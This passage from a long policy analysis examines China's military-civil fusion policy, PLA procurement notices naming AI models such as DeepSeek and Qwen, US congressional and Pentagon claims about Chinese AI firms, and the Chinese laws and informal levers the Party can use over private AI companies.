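The start-up could also move to a demonstration zone. By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial bases with tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure for civilian companies entering the defence supply chain (Liao and Arostegui, 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*). Some zones specialise, such as one in Hainan for maritime technology.

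Several mechanisms can shorten this route. In 2017 the CMC's Science and Technology Commission created a rapid-response unit in Shenzhen, probably modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to find commercial technology that the PLA could use quickly. It has supported work on drone swarms and opened branches in other regions. The PLA also runs competitions. The Rocket Force held one for AI that recognises objects in images, which Kania thinks could help automate targeting. Officials can also offer advanced civilian technologies "green channels", or fast tracks, which would presumably spare the start-up some paperwork or shorten its wait for approval.

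Military-civil fusion draws on civilian personnel as well as civilian products. Shanghai formed a militia unit with drones as early as 2015, mainly for reconnaissance. Planners want future militia and reserve units to recruit AI technicians and e-sports players.

These mechanisms depend on the start-up wanting to take part. The Party could pressure it, and American officials have claimed that Chinese law obliges companies to share their technology with the PLA. But Kania doubts that coercion would work on a large scale, and she finds that Chinese policy has focused on offering incentives and removing obstacles.

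### A name that went missing

Xi's government promoted fusion loudly for several years and then stopped using the name in most public documents.

| Document | What happened to "military-civil fusion" |
|---|---|
| Five-year plan, March 2016 | It had its own subsection |
| Party constitution, October 2017 | The Party added it as a major strategy |
| Government work report, March 2019 | It appeared for the last time in these annual reports |
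| Defence white paper, 2019 | It appeared in passing, and the official English text called it "aligning civil and military endeavors" |
| Five-year plan, March 2021 | Absent |
| Party constitution, revised 2022 | Still present, as one of seven strategies |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Absent |

Officials most likely dropped the name because of foreign criticism. The US government had begun to cite fusion as a reason to treat ordinary Chinese companies and universities as part of the PLA. In 2020 it barred some Chinese students and researchers with links to fusion organisations, and restricted American investment in companies that supported the Chinese military. The likely reason for dropping the name does not show what officials did with the policy itself.

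In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, Martinson argues that the Chinese authorities continued military-civil fusion (MCF) but hid it. The provincial commissions stayed open. Shandong's was still operating in 2025, and the Fujian government's website still lists its commission's office. In January 2021 Guangdong published a five-year plan that contained nothing substantial about fusion except a promise, in the appendix, of a separate plan for the "Deep Development of MCF". Martinson infers that other provinces drafted similar plans and that a national one almost certainly exists, though none has been found. He also found that a naval research laboratory in Qingdao had removed "maritime MCF" from its name but kept developing ways to detect submarines.

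Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, thinks a larger policy replaced fusion. Its full official name is the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". It aims to coordinate the civilian economy, the security agencies and the military so that they work towards the same goals, and it covers matters that have little to do with selling technology to the PLA, such as strategic reserves. In March 2023 Xi gave military delegates to the National People's Congress six priorities:

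1. Support joint innovation on strategic projects and make China self-reliant in advanced technology.
2. Develop strategic capabilities in emerging technologies faster.
3. Strengthen the defence industry and its supply chains.
4. Build up strategic reserves and infrastructure.
5. Coordinate economic development better with national security.
6. Help the PLA reach its 2027 goals and, later, become a world leader.

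Cheung counted how often the phrase appeared in four major Chinese news outlets and on the defence ministry's website. It averaged fewer than 20 mentions a year from 2017 to 2021, then reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023. He thinks officials had kept it obscure to avoid the kind of attention that fusion had attracted.

Martinson and Cheung therefore agree that Beijing wanted to hide something from foreigners. They differ over whether fusion continues much as before or has become, as Cheung presents it, one of the strategies that make up a larger system. The timing supports Cheung's view, because Xi first used the new phrase at a meeting of the fusion commission in 2017, when officials were still advertising fusion widely. The phrase cannot have started as a replacement for an embarrassing name, although it may have become one. An expert at the PLA's National Defense University also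 wrote in 2023 that the fusion commission was responsible for designing and supervising national strategic integration.

But Guangdong's promised plan and the wording of the Party constitution suggest that fusion also kept its name and some separate planning. Both accounts can be true if fusion survives as a programme within national strategic integration and officials avoid its name in public.

A third possibility is that the policy really has shrunk. The Party probably did not abolish fusion, since the commissions survive, but they could have little to do. The evidence for the central commission is also older than the evidence for the provinces. Martinson cites references to its office up to 2022, and Cheung's latest description of its work dates from May 2023.

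The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure the name of a major state fund that invests in dual-use technology. This suggests that China has not completely retreated from military-civil fusion, because the companies would have nothing to obscure if they had no connection to the fund. They may have acted without instructions from Beijing, since they risked sanctions themselves.

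Counting how often officials mention fusion is a poor way to measure a partial retreat from it. Kania notes that when Party leaders declare a priority, organisations tend to attach its name to whatever they are already doing. The number of fusion projects in 2017 was therefore probably inflated, and a fall after 2019 may only mean that the name had stopped being useful. Spending and contracts would be much better evidence. Many analysts still treat fusion as active, for example in Asia Society's *PLA Watch 19* (2026) and the Institute for Security and Development Policy's August 2026 brief on chips, *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*. But this is partly because foreigners now use the old name for almost any cooperation between Chinese companies and the PLA.

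Martinson concludes more broadly that researchers cannot infer much from what the Chinese authorities leave out of official documents. In 2013 Xinhua published a summary of a speech by Xi about making China a maritime power. Staff at Xiamen University later put the full text online by mistake, and it included a call to modernise the navy faster that Xinhua had left out. If China had an AGI project, its published plans might well not mention it either, though the omission would not be evidence that the project exists.

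### What the 2026 plan asks for

The government published its new five-year plan on 13 March 2026. Martinson found no direct mention of fusion in it, while Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, identifies section 56 as being about fusion. Both can be right, because the plan describes the activity without using the old name. The 2021 plan did the same when it called for joint military and civilian planning in fields including AI and quantum technology.

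According to Tang, much of section 56 repeats earlier plans. It covers common standards, the sharing of resources between the military and local governments, and the inclusion of defence needs in major infrastructure. Several items had not appeared in a five-year plan since Xi came to power:

- a process for submitting military requirements
- joint planning between the military and local governments
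- better green channels for bringing advanced civilian technology into the PLA
- protection for critical targets

Tang suspects that some of the additions came from local governments and companies, because the Central Committee's earlier recommendations, which he thinks the PLA largely wrote, did not include them. If so, some of the demand for fusion comes from people who hope to sell to the PLA. But his only evidence is a comparison of two documents, and he had no access to the drafting.

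"Concealment" is therefore too strong a word for the policy as a whole. Anyone can read in the plan that the government wants civilian technology to reach the PLA faster, but outsiders cannot see the detailed plans, budgets or commission decisions they would need to tell how much of it happens.

Tang also takes the repetition as a sign of disappointment. If companies could enter the defence market easily, the government would not need fast tracks around its own procedures. He still thinks this plan may do better than earlier ones, because more specific regulations support it and the purges have shown officials that they can be punished for disobedience. The second reason is doubtful, because fear may make an official follow a clear order but is less likely to make him choose an unknown supplier whose product might fail.

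### What fusion has achieved

Liao and Arostegui argue that, because of the reforms, universities, private companies and institutes now sustain long-term work on dual-use technology. They list hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and AI-assisted command systems among the products. It is unclear how much fusion contributed to the PLA's impressive new weapons, because state institutes would have worked on many of the same things anyway. Kania mentions a report that China's first home-built aircraft carrier reached a fusion rate of nearly 80 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as fusion.

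The policy was originally meant to save money, but there is little evidence that it has. Lafferty noted in 2019 that Chinese experts still described efficiency as a future benefit of fusion, which he took as a sign that they had little data to cite. The experts also complained that poor management had caused needless duplication and enormous waste, which were among the problems fusion was meant to fix.

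Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies were involved in defence projects in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. That year the army's newspaper warned that progress was slow in some regions and had stalled in others. Kania thinks the share of companies has probably risen since, and notes that a few important suppliers can matter more than many minor ones. This seems especially true of AI, where the PLA would gain more from one leading laboratory than from hundreds of ordinary software companies.

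Chinese officials have tended to blame slow progress on ignorance. An annual report that two government bodies oversee found that some people thought any contact between soldiers and civilians counted as fusion. The usual remedy has been more education and firmer guidance from above. Lafferty sees signs that the incentives of national and local officials are badly aligned, which is a more convincing explanation. Local officials have to reorganise local industry, while the PLA gets the benefit. Defence companies are happy to sell to civilians, but they gain little by bringing civilian suppliers into their own work.

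State ownership makes this worse. Ten state conglomerates dominate the defence industry, and Liao and Arostegui explain that their executives hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who buy from them. The resulting contracts often have vague specifications and flexible deadlines. Among Chinese companies in the world's 500 largest, state-owned ones earned a 1.2 percent return on assets, compared with 3.2 percent for private ones. Those figures cover every industry, so they are only indirect evidence about arms makers. The Party also has reason to tolerate some inefficiency, because it wants companies it can mobilise in a war.

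A private company considering PLA work has to weigh the possible profit against complex licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection for its intellectual property. A law could at least clarify ownership. Officials and experts proposed one in 2012 and again in 2018, but the government has never published the draft. Because of American sanctions, a company that wins even a modest PLA contract may also lose access to foreign technology and investors.

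Some suppliers that appear private also belong to the state. China Far East International Tendering presented itself as a civilian contractor but was a subsidiary of one of the ten conglomerates. In 2024 it was implicated in a major leak of classified information while handling purchases for a PLA unit.

The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* reports that private companies are finally becoming a significant force in defence procurement, although red tape, corruption and sanctions still hold them back. In 2025 the authorities were still trying to simplify the certification that private suppliers need, nearly a decade after they began.

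The PLA has also turned to civilians to supervise its suppliers, because it had too few officers to do the work. By 2022 civilians made up about 80 percent of the military representatives who check contracts and production. Many came straight from private companies. According to state media, they needed retraining in military and political matters before they could supervise effectively. Liao and Arostegui think supervision is weakest inside private companies, which know less about military rules than the state conglomerates do.

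Corruption has been another obstacle, including in the Equipment Development Department, which was supposed to open the market. In July 2022 the department helped issue new integrity rules for the arms industry and took part in a joint inspection of it. Li Shangfu, the purged defence minister, had once headed the department. Removing him and his associates may have cleared the way for new suppliers. But officials who have watched their predecessors go to prison may prefer a familiar state company, since nobody is likely to question that choice.

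Counting licensed suppliers misses technology that the PLA acquires without the maker's cooperation. In August 2025 the robot manufacturer Unitree said that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, this is more or less true, but the Party brought the military to Unitree through channels that didn't require a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. Kania gives a similar example, a small ground robot from the drone maker DJI that the Eastern Theatre Command reportedly used in urban warfare training.

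This route avoids most of the obstacles that have slowed fusion, because the PLA or an intermediary can buy what is already on sale. It could work for AI models too, if their developers release them to the public. But the PLA gets only products that a company has already chosen to make, and it cannot decide what the company researches next or keep the results secret. An AGI project would need both secrecy and control over the research, and after a decade of fusion there is little public evidence that the Party can obtain these from a leading private laboratory through incentives alone.

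## What the PLA buys from AI suppliers

Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's dealings with AI companies comes from PLA procurement notices. A unit can publish a request for proposals, which describes the product it wants and invites bids. It can later publish an award notice with the winner's name and often the price. The PLA publishes these notices to attract suppliers, so they cover only purchases it is willing to advertise.

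### Who wins the contracts

The largest public study of the award notices is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It collected 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study used keyword searches and language models to find them, with some of the models' work checked by hand. It counted a purchase as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, which includes language models but also self-driving vehicles, virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and factory robots.

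1,560 organisations won at least one contract. To focus on regular suppliers, McFaul and colleagues kept only those with two or more. If a subsidiary named its parent company on its website, they credited the subsidiary's contracts to the parent. This left 338 entities, which they sorted into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership.

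The state's traditional suppliers won the most contracts. Of the 15 entities with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The leading companies were three of the big conglomerates: CETC (electronics), CASC (missiles and spacecraft) and Norinco (weapons for the ground forces). Branches of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also ranked high, as did the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the arms industry.

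Yet nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 entities, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. There were about 250 of these vendors, averaging about three contracts each, while a conglomerate has decades of experience with the PLA and many subsidiaries whose contracts all count towards its total. Across all groups, 25 entities won 23 percent of the contracts. The PLA therefore uses a few large suppliers constantly and many small ones occasionally.

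The study's definition is broad, so the 764 contracts include some that were not for language models, or even for software. Many of the vendors advertise "dual-use" products that they also sell to civilian customers. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010. Some may be less private than they look, since McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own reports and think many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The tendering company in the previous section similarly passed as civilian although a conglomerate owned it.

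The PLA gave a price in 2,090 of the notices, and these contracts came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The total is a tiny part of China's military spending, which McFaul and colleagues put at several hundred billion dollars a year, and it would not finance a leading AI laboratory for long. Companies have reason to compete even for small contracts, because a supplier that does well on a public contract may get access to others that the PLA offers by invitation only, and these often pay better than civilian work. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies. The public contracts may therefore lead to a larger market that outsiders cannot see.

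McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases during the two years. Their data for early 2023 are incomplete, so the fairest comparison is of May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16. Their total value rose by 12.5 percent. This growth is steady but not dramatic, and some of it could come from the PLA publishing a larger share of its contracts.

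Whether more private companies supply the PLA than before is harder to tell. The data cover only two years, so they cannot show how many did so a decade ago, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy is responsible for the number they found. A long list of bidders can also give a false impression of competition. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities from procurement in its Central Theatre Command for coordinating their bids on two research projects, one of them for an algorithm that finds connections in data. Three of the four universities belong to the Seven Sons.

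### What the PLA asks for

Award notices identify the sellers but contain little detail about the products. A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), therefore examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later studies.

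Many of the requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander might do. Some units wanted systems to collect news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension abroad. Others wanted help with choosing targets or allocating resources. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted better ways to detect American ships and submarines, to counter American satellites, to recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and to make and detect deepfakes.

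The requests for decision-support systems matter most for the question of command. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The purges have presumably made them more attractive. The requested systems would advise officers or help them coordinate equipment, which is much more modest than what an AGI that could replace staff officers would do. But the requests show that the PLA already wants software to do part of its staff work.

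Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, building prototypes and trying again quickly. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many units seem to be buying separate tools for their own needs, which is almost the opposite of how Zhou Enlai's committee organised the bomb programme. A laboratory could adapt an existing general-purpose model with these budgets and deadlines, but it could not develop a leading one.

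The requests were surprisingly explicit about sensitive matters such as space and cyber operations. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA gave so much detail because it wanted commercial companies with no military experience to understand what it needed. This is plausible, but if so, the requests probably over-represent work the PLA was prepared to give to newcomers, because it would have less reason to advertise a project it intended for CETC.

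A request also shows only what a unit hoped to get. The PLA may have received no acceptable bid, or bought a system that failed. It does not publish every award, so the 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not show that it bought about a third of what it wanted. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Readers cannot easily check their interpretation, because the original documents are no longer online and the study omits references to them.

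### Notices that name a model

The CSET studies end in December 2024, just before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap and capable reasoning model. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the company's help. Language models have many military uses. Pentagon officials quoted by DefenseScoop mention writing code for cyber operations, answering decision-makers' questions and tailoring material for influence campaigns.

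PLA buyers soon began to ask for DeepSeek by name. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents over six months that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of these contracts. That is a small number of documents for a procurement platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day, but a unit can also use DeepSeek without naming it in a public notice.

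Reuters examined some of the same material before Jamestown published it. Its journalists found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. DeepSeek, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry did not reply to their questions. Taipei Times (2025) and BusinessWorld carried the Reuters report.

More recent examples come from the US Congress. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation was mainly about American companies that use these models, as House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains, but they also examined PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the notices:

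| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network that staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for developing software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax |
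| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions, running locally | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking computer systems | DeepSeek |

The May document was a request for comments, an early step before a purchase. None of the notices proves that the PLA used a model in a real operation, and IANS points out that the committees did not identify any such use. The January notice mentions a command system, but the PLA was buying servers that could run the models for development work. It may still have been far from using them to command troops.

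The committees were also making a political case, which gave them a reason to emphasise military links. Both chairmen are Republicans who want Congress to limit the use of Chinese models. Their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Still, a procurement notice is good evidence of what a buyer wanted, regardless of who finds it.

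In the July medical notice, the PLA would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. In May it named four families of models. If buyers can substitute one model for another this easily, no single company can do much to keep language models out of the PLA, and the PLA does not need a special relationship with any one company.

### Buying, downloading and commanding

The medical notice shows how little a company may have to do with the military use of its model. A contractor could download Alibaba's Qwen, install it on a PLA hospital's servers, adjust it to the hospital's forms and train the doctors. The PLA would pay the contractor, while Alibaba would receive nothing and might never hear about it.

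If the hospital instead bought a service from Alibaba, the company would know who its customer was. Alibaba's engineers would probably maintain the system and fix its mistakes, and its managers could ask for more money or decline to renew the contract. The PLA would get expert help but would depend on the company. Most of the award notices in CSET's study record this kind of relationship, though usually with much less famous suppliers.

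The PLA or the Party would need much more power to command the laboratory that makes Qwen than to use its models. It would have to be able to tell researchers what to work on, decide how they used their chips, and stop the company from releasing the results. Whoever ran a state AGI project would need this power, though a hospital does not.

The PLA does not gain control of Alibaba by downloading its Qwen models, just as American companies that use them do not. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food-delivery company, both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

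Commentators often blur the distinction between military contracts with DeepSeek and contracts for tools that use its models. In December 2025 nine Republican committee chairmen asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on its list of military companies. Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025), citing Jamestown, states that DeepSeek has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. But a contract for a tool based on DeepSeek's model may be with another company. DeepSeek could also have military contracts of its own, but notices that only name its models do not establish this.

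Downloading a model has some advantages for an army. The PLA can run the model on an isolated network, so neither the developer nor a foreign intelligence service sees the questions that officers ask. The developer also cannot switch the model off. And the PLA pays almost nothing for a model that thousands of civilian users have tested.

When the PLA uses openly released models, it gets the same ones as everyone else, including its enemies. It also depends on companies continuing to release their best work. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If developers stopped publishing their parameters, the PLA would have to buy access or ask the Party to obtain it.

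Procurement notices are very unlikely to reveal that a laboratory had come under military command, because they exclude classified work and a leader who took over a laboratory would have no reason to invite bids for it. Other signs might be easier to find, such as a company ceasing to publish research or release models, well-known scientists disappearing from conferences, or large numbers of chips going to an unidentified customer. Each could also have an ordinary commercial explanation, so several would have to appear together to be good evidence of military command.

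### The visitors at Zhipu

The House committees' most serious claim about a Chinese AI company, as reported by IANS, is that people associated with a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The claim does not come from procurement records. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is one of China's leading AI developers and makes the GLM models. In an annex, the committees identified the unit as the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which they understand to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

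The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a channel to the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase when their information is plausible and credibly sourced, but too weak or too little corroborated for a firmer judgement. The committees may have meant the same. They did not say what the visitors discussed. They received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex, so they may have better evidence than they published, but outsiders cannot assess it.

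If the account is accurate, the unit visited Zhipu several times even though it could have downloaded the company's models. The committees' foreword cites the American standards institute NIST, which rated a recent Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks. The unit may have wanted something that a download does not provide, such as technical help, a version adapted to its needs or early access to the next model. It may also have come for a sales demonstration or to warn the company about Zhipu's security. In most of these cases Zhipu would be a supplier or adviser to the unit, so the meetings are weak evidence that the unit gives Zhipu orders.

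IANS includes no reply from Zhipu or the other Chinese developers. Zhipu had already rejected a similar accusation from the US government, which restricted the company's access to American technology in 2025 for allegedly helping the PLA with AI research. Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*.

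That article also describes an older connection with the security services. From 2018 to 2021, four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project that analysed social media, detected events and mapped the links between people. One of its two funders was an institute that, according to Britain's security service MI5, has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security. China's embassy in London called the allegations baseless, and the founders did not respond to requests for comment. Nobody has shown that the founders knew about the alleged ties.

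Unlike the buyer of a finished product, a research sponsor can influence what scientists study, so this project comes closer to direction than any of the DeepSeek tenders. But its budget was only 2.94 million yuan, some of which came from China's ordinary science foundation, and it began before Zhipu existed. The alleged link is also to the civilian intelligence ministry, not the PLA. If both accounts are true, at least two security organisations have taken an interest in people at the same company, but neither account indicates that either organisation was in charge.

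### The Pentagon's list of military companies

The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies". News reports often cite it as proof that a company works for the PLA. Congress required the list in a defence law for 2021, partly so that the US government would not support the PLA by accident. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, the maker of the messaging service WeChat. In June 2026 it published a new version that included Alibaba and Baidu, which both objected and deny that they are military companies.

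The legal test is much broader than the name of the list suggests. A company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also either be owned by, controlled by or an agent of the PLA or another body under the CMC, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

Congress defined such contributors broadly. They can include companies that have research partnerships with China's industry ministry, hold military production licences, belong to a military-civil fusion zone or advertise on military procurement platforms. A large Chinese technology company could meet one of these conditions without selling the PLA anything important. The Pentagon may therefore be entitled to list Alibaba even if Alibaba is right that it is not a military company in the ordinary sense.

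The law treats ownership by the PLA and a modest link to fusion policy as equivalent, although they have very different implications for who controls the company. This makes some sense given the law's purpose, since an American official who wants to avoid strengthening the PLA may not care whether a supplier acts under orders or for profit. But readers can learn very little from the list about who could direct Alibaba's researchers unless the Pentagon also publishes which condition the company met and the evidence for it.

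Courts have sometimes found that evidence insufficient. In 2021 a federal court in Washington sided with the smartphone maker Xiaomi against an earlier listing because the government had not adequately shown Xiaomi's connection to the Chinese military. Republic World reported that the nine chairmen, in their letter of December 2025, asked the Pentagon to list Xiaomi again and cited its work on dual-use robots and with military medical researchers. If they are right, this work would make Xiaomi a supplier and research partner of the PLA, but the company would still choose its own products and managers, subject to whatever the Party can demand of any private company in China.

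## What the Party can make a private AI company do

American officials have claimed that the Party already commands the technology of every company in China. Vice-President Mike Pence said in a lecture, *Mike Pence, US-China Affairs* (2019), that private, state-owned and foreign companies must all share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim to a technology industry audience in San Francisco on 13 January 2020 (date from South China Morning Post, 2020). He said that Chinese companies and researchers must share their technology "under penalty of law" (quoted in Deccan Herald, *Make sure US technology doesn't power Orwellian surveillance state*).

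Pence did not name the law. Three Chinese statutes come closest to what he described, but none imposes a general duty to give technology to the PLA in peacetime.

### What the statutes require

| Law | Who can make demands | What they can demand, and when | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Civilian and military intelligence agencies | "Necessary" help with intelligence work, at any time | Fees for property they use, and payment for losses |
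| National Defense Law (2020) | The state, for defence mobilisation | Equipment, premises and other property | "Fair and reasonable", for direct economic losses |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (revised 2026) | Military and civilian authorities, once the legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation | Civilian property and support services, with some preparation in peacetime | A chapter of the law covers it |

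The National Intelligence Law is the best support for Pence and Pompeo's position. It obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", even when no emergency has been declared. The agencies that can ask for help include the PLA's intelligence bodies. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

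The law gives the state considerable power to demand an AI company's information and expertise, but much less power to direct its research. If a PLA intelligence unit wanted the company's records on a foreign user, or an engineer's help in breaking into a network, the company would have very little ground for refusing. If a weapons institute wanted the company to redesign its next model, officials would have to interpret "intelligence work" very broadly to require it.

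Under the National Defense Law, the state can take property for mobilisation. Local governments must compensate the owners for their direct economic losses, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). For an AI laboratory, this could leave out the largest losses. If officials took over its data centre for six months, the wear on its chips would clearly be a direct loss. Losing customers to a competitor and failing to finish a model probably would not be, although these losses could be far larger.

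The strongest powers are in the mobilisation law. The 2010 version allowed the State Council and the CMC to mobilise civilians in a war or in response to a threat to China's sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity or security. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* quotes its rule that "all citizens and organizations must accept the requisition of civilian resources" during mobilisation. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the system also covers non-war emergencies.

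The legislature's standing committee adopted a broader version of the defence mobilisation law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Threats to China's "development interests" now count as grounds for mobilisation, and the state must promote advanced technologies in mobilisation work, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). An official who thought foreign limits on chip sales threatened China's development could now make a legal case for mobilising the AI industry. The revised law also adds expropriation to the older power of requisition, according to Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis*. In Chinese law, requisition normally means temporary use, while expropriation transfers ownership.

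According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), officials can requisition almost any civilian facility or equipment once mobilisation begins, and companies in listed sectors, including telecommunications and network security, must provide defence services. Special measures must be necessary, reasonable and timely. Datenna thinks the law removes any legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the military's needs. But its own summary limits the new data powers to material closely related to mobilisation. Datenna also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells tools for tracing such connections.

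These powers require a general or partial mobilisation, which only the legislature's standing committee can decide on, according to the translation in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*. Under the 2010 law, the president was then to initiate it (Library of Congress, 2010). The Party controls both, so neither is likely to refuse its leaders. But a mobilisation order would be very hard to hide, and foreign governments would learn from it that China was preparing for a crisis. The law is therefore poorly suited to a secret AGI project, at least until secrecy no longer mattered.

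A court would be unlikely to help a company that objected. The Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue over a requisition or the compensation for it, but courts may not hear cases about acts of state in national defence. A court might therefore hear a dispute over compensation for a company's servers, but probably not a challenge to an order from the CMC. American officials see this as the main difference between the two countries. IPVM's *US State Department* quotes the department as saying that Google or Facebook would almost certainly sue if the US government demanded all their user data.

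Pence and Pompeo were therefore wrong about the text of the law but closer to the truth about a company's position in practice. A company's lawyers could often show that an official had no legal right to what he wanted, but they would have to decide whether to tell him so, knowing that he or his colleagues also controlled the company's permits and contracts and its staff's freedom to travel.

### Levers that need no emergency

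In ordinary times, officials have several ways to influence AI companies, but most are much better at stopping a company from doing something than at making it do something difficult. Cunningham draws a similar distinction between negative and positive control of nuclear weapons.

Party rules call for a Party cell in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Unlike a commissar in a brigade, the cell's secretary has no legal right to co-sign the chief executive's orders, though he may also be a senior manager. In April 2018, regulators closed a joke-sharing app run by ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, then published an apology and promised to strengthen Party-building in the company. This is good evidence that officials could make ByteDance change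 its content and public language, but it is no evidence that the company's Party cell directs its AI research.

Small state shareholdings can give officials a more formal role in a company. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes "golden shares", stakes of often just 1 percent that carry special rights, most notably a veto over critical decisions such as investments and senior appointments. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

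The state took a larger minority stake in the voice-recognition company iFlytek. A subsidiary of state-owned China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of the company and still held about 12 percent in 2021. The subsidiary nominates at least one member of a board committee that advises on long-term strategy, major investments and research priorities, but it promised not to increase its stake without the controlling shareholders' consent. The state can therefore learn about iFlytek's plans early and argue for changes, but it cannot use this stake alone to take over the company.

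Regulators also decide which AI services reach the Chinese public. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after receiving approval. The rules do not apply to systems that a company does not offer to the public. They can therefore delay a company's income but give officials little control over unreleased models, which would make up most of an AGI project.

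State money should work better for getting companies to do something. Cheng and Lim report that Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research and the training of AI models. The inland province of Guizhou attracts data centres with cheap electricity and land. This support comes mostly from local governments competing with one another, so a company that dislikes one city's conditions can often look elsewhere. Depending on public customers is riskier for a company. Revenue at the facial-recognition company SenseTime fell 10.6 percent in 2023, and Cheng and Lim link the drop to unpaid public contracts and lower income from "smart city" projects.

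Travel restrictions are harder to confirm. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but the government has not published such a rule. The authorities would have a clear motive, because an official who takes over a laboratory gains much less if its scientists have left. Of the 52 important people in Chinese AI whom The Wire China profiled in early 2025, about half had pursued graduate education in the West and 16 had worked for Microsoft, so many of them could probably find well-paid work abroad.

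The government can also prevent founders from selling their companies to foreign buyers. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which makes an AI agent and had moved from China to Singapore. The following month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April 2026 the state planning agency reportedly prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Moving the headquarters to Singapore evidently did not prevent Beijing from intervening while the company still had people or technology in China.

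### DeepSeek

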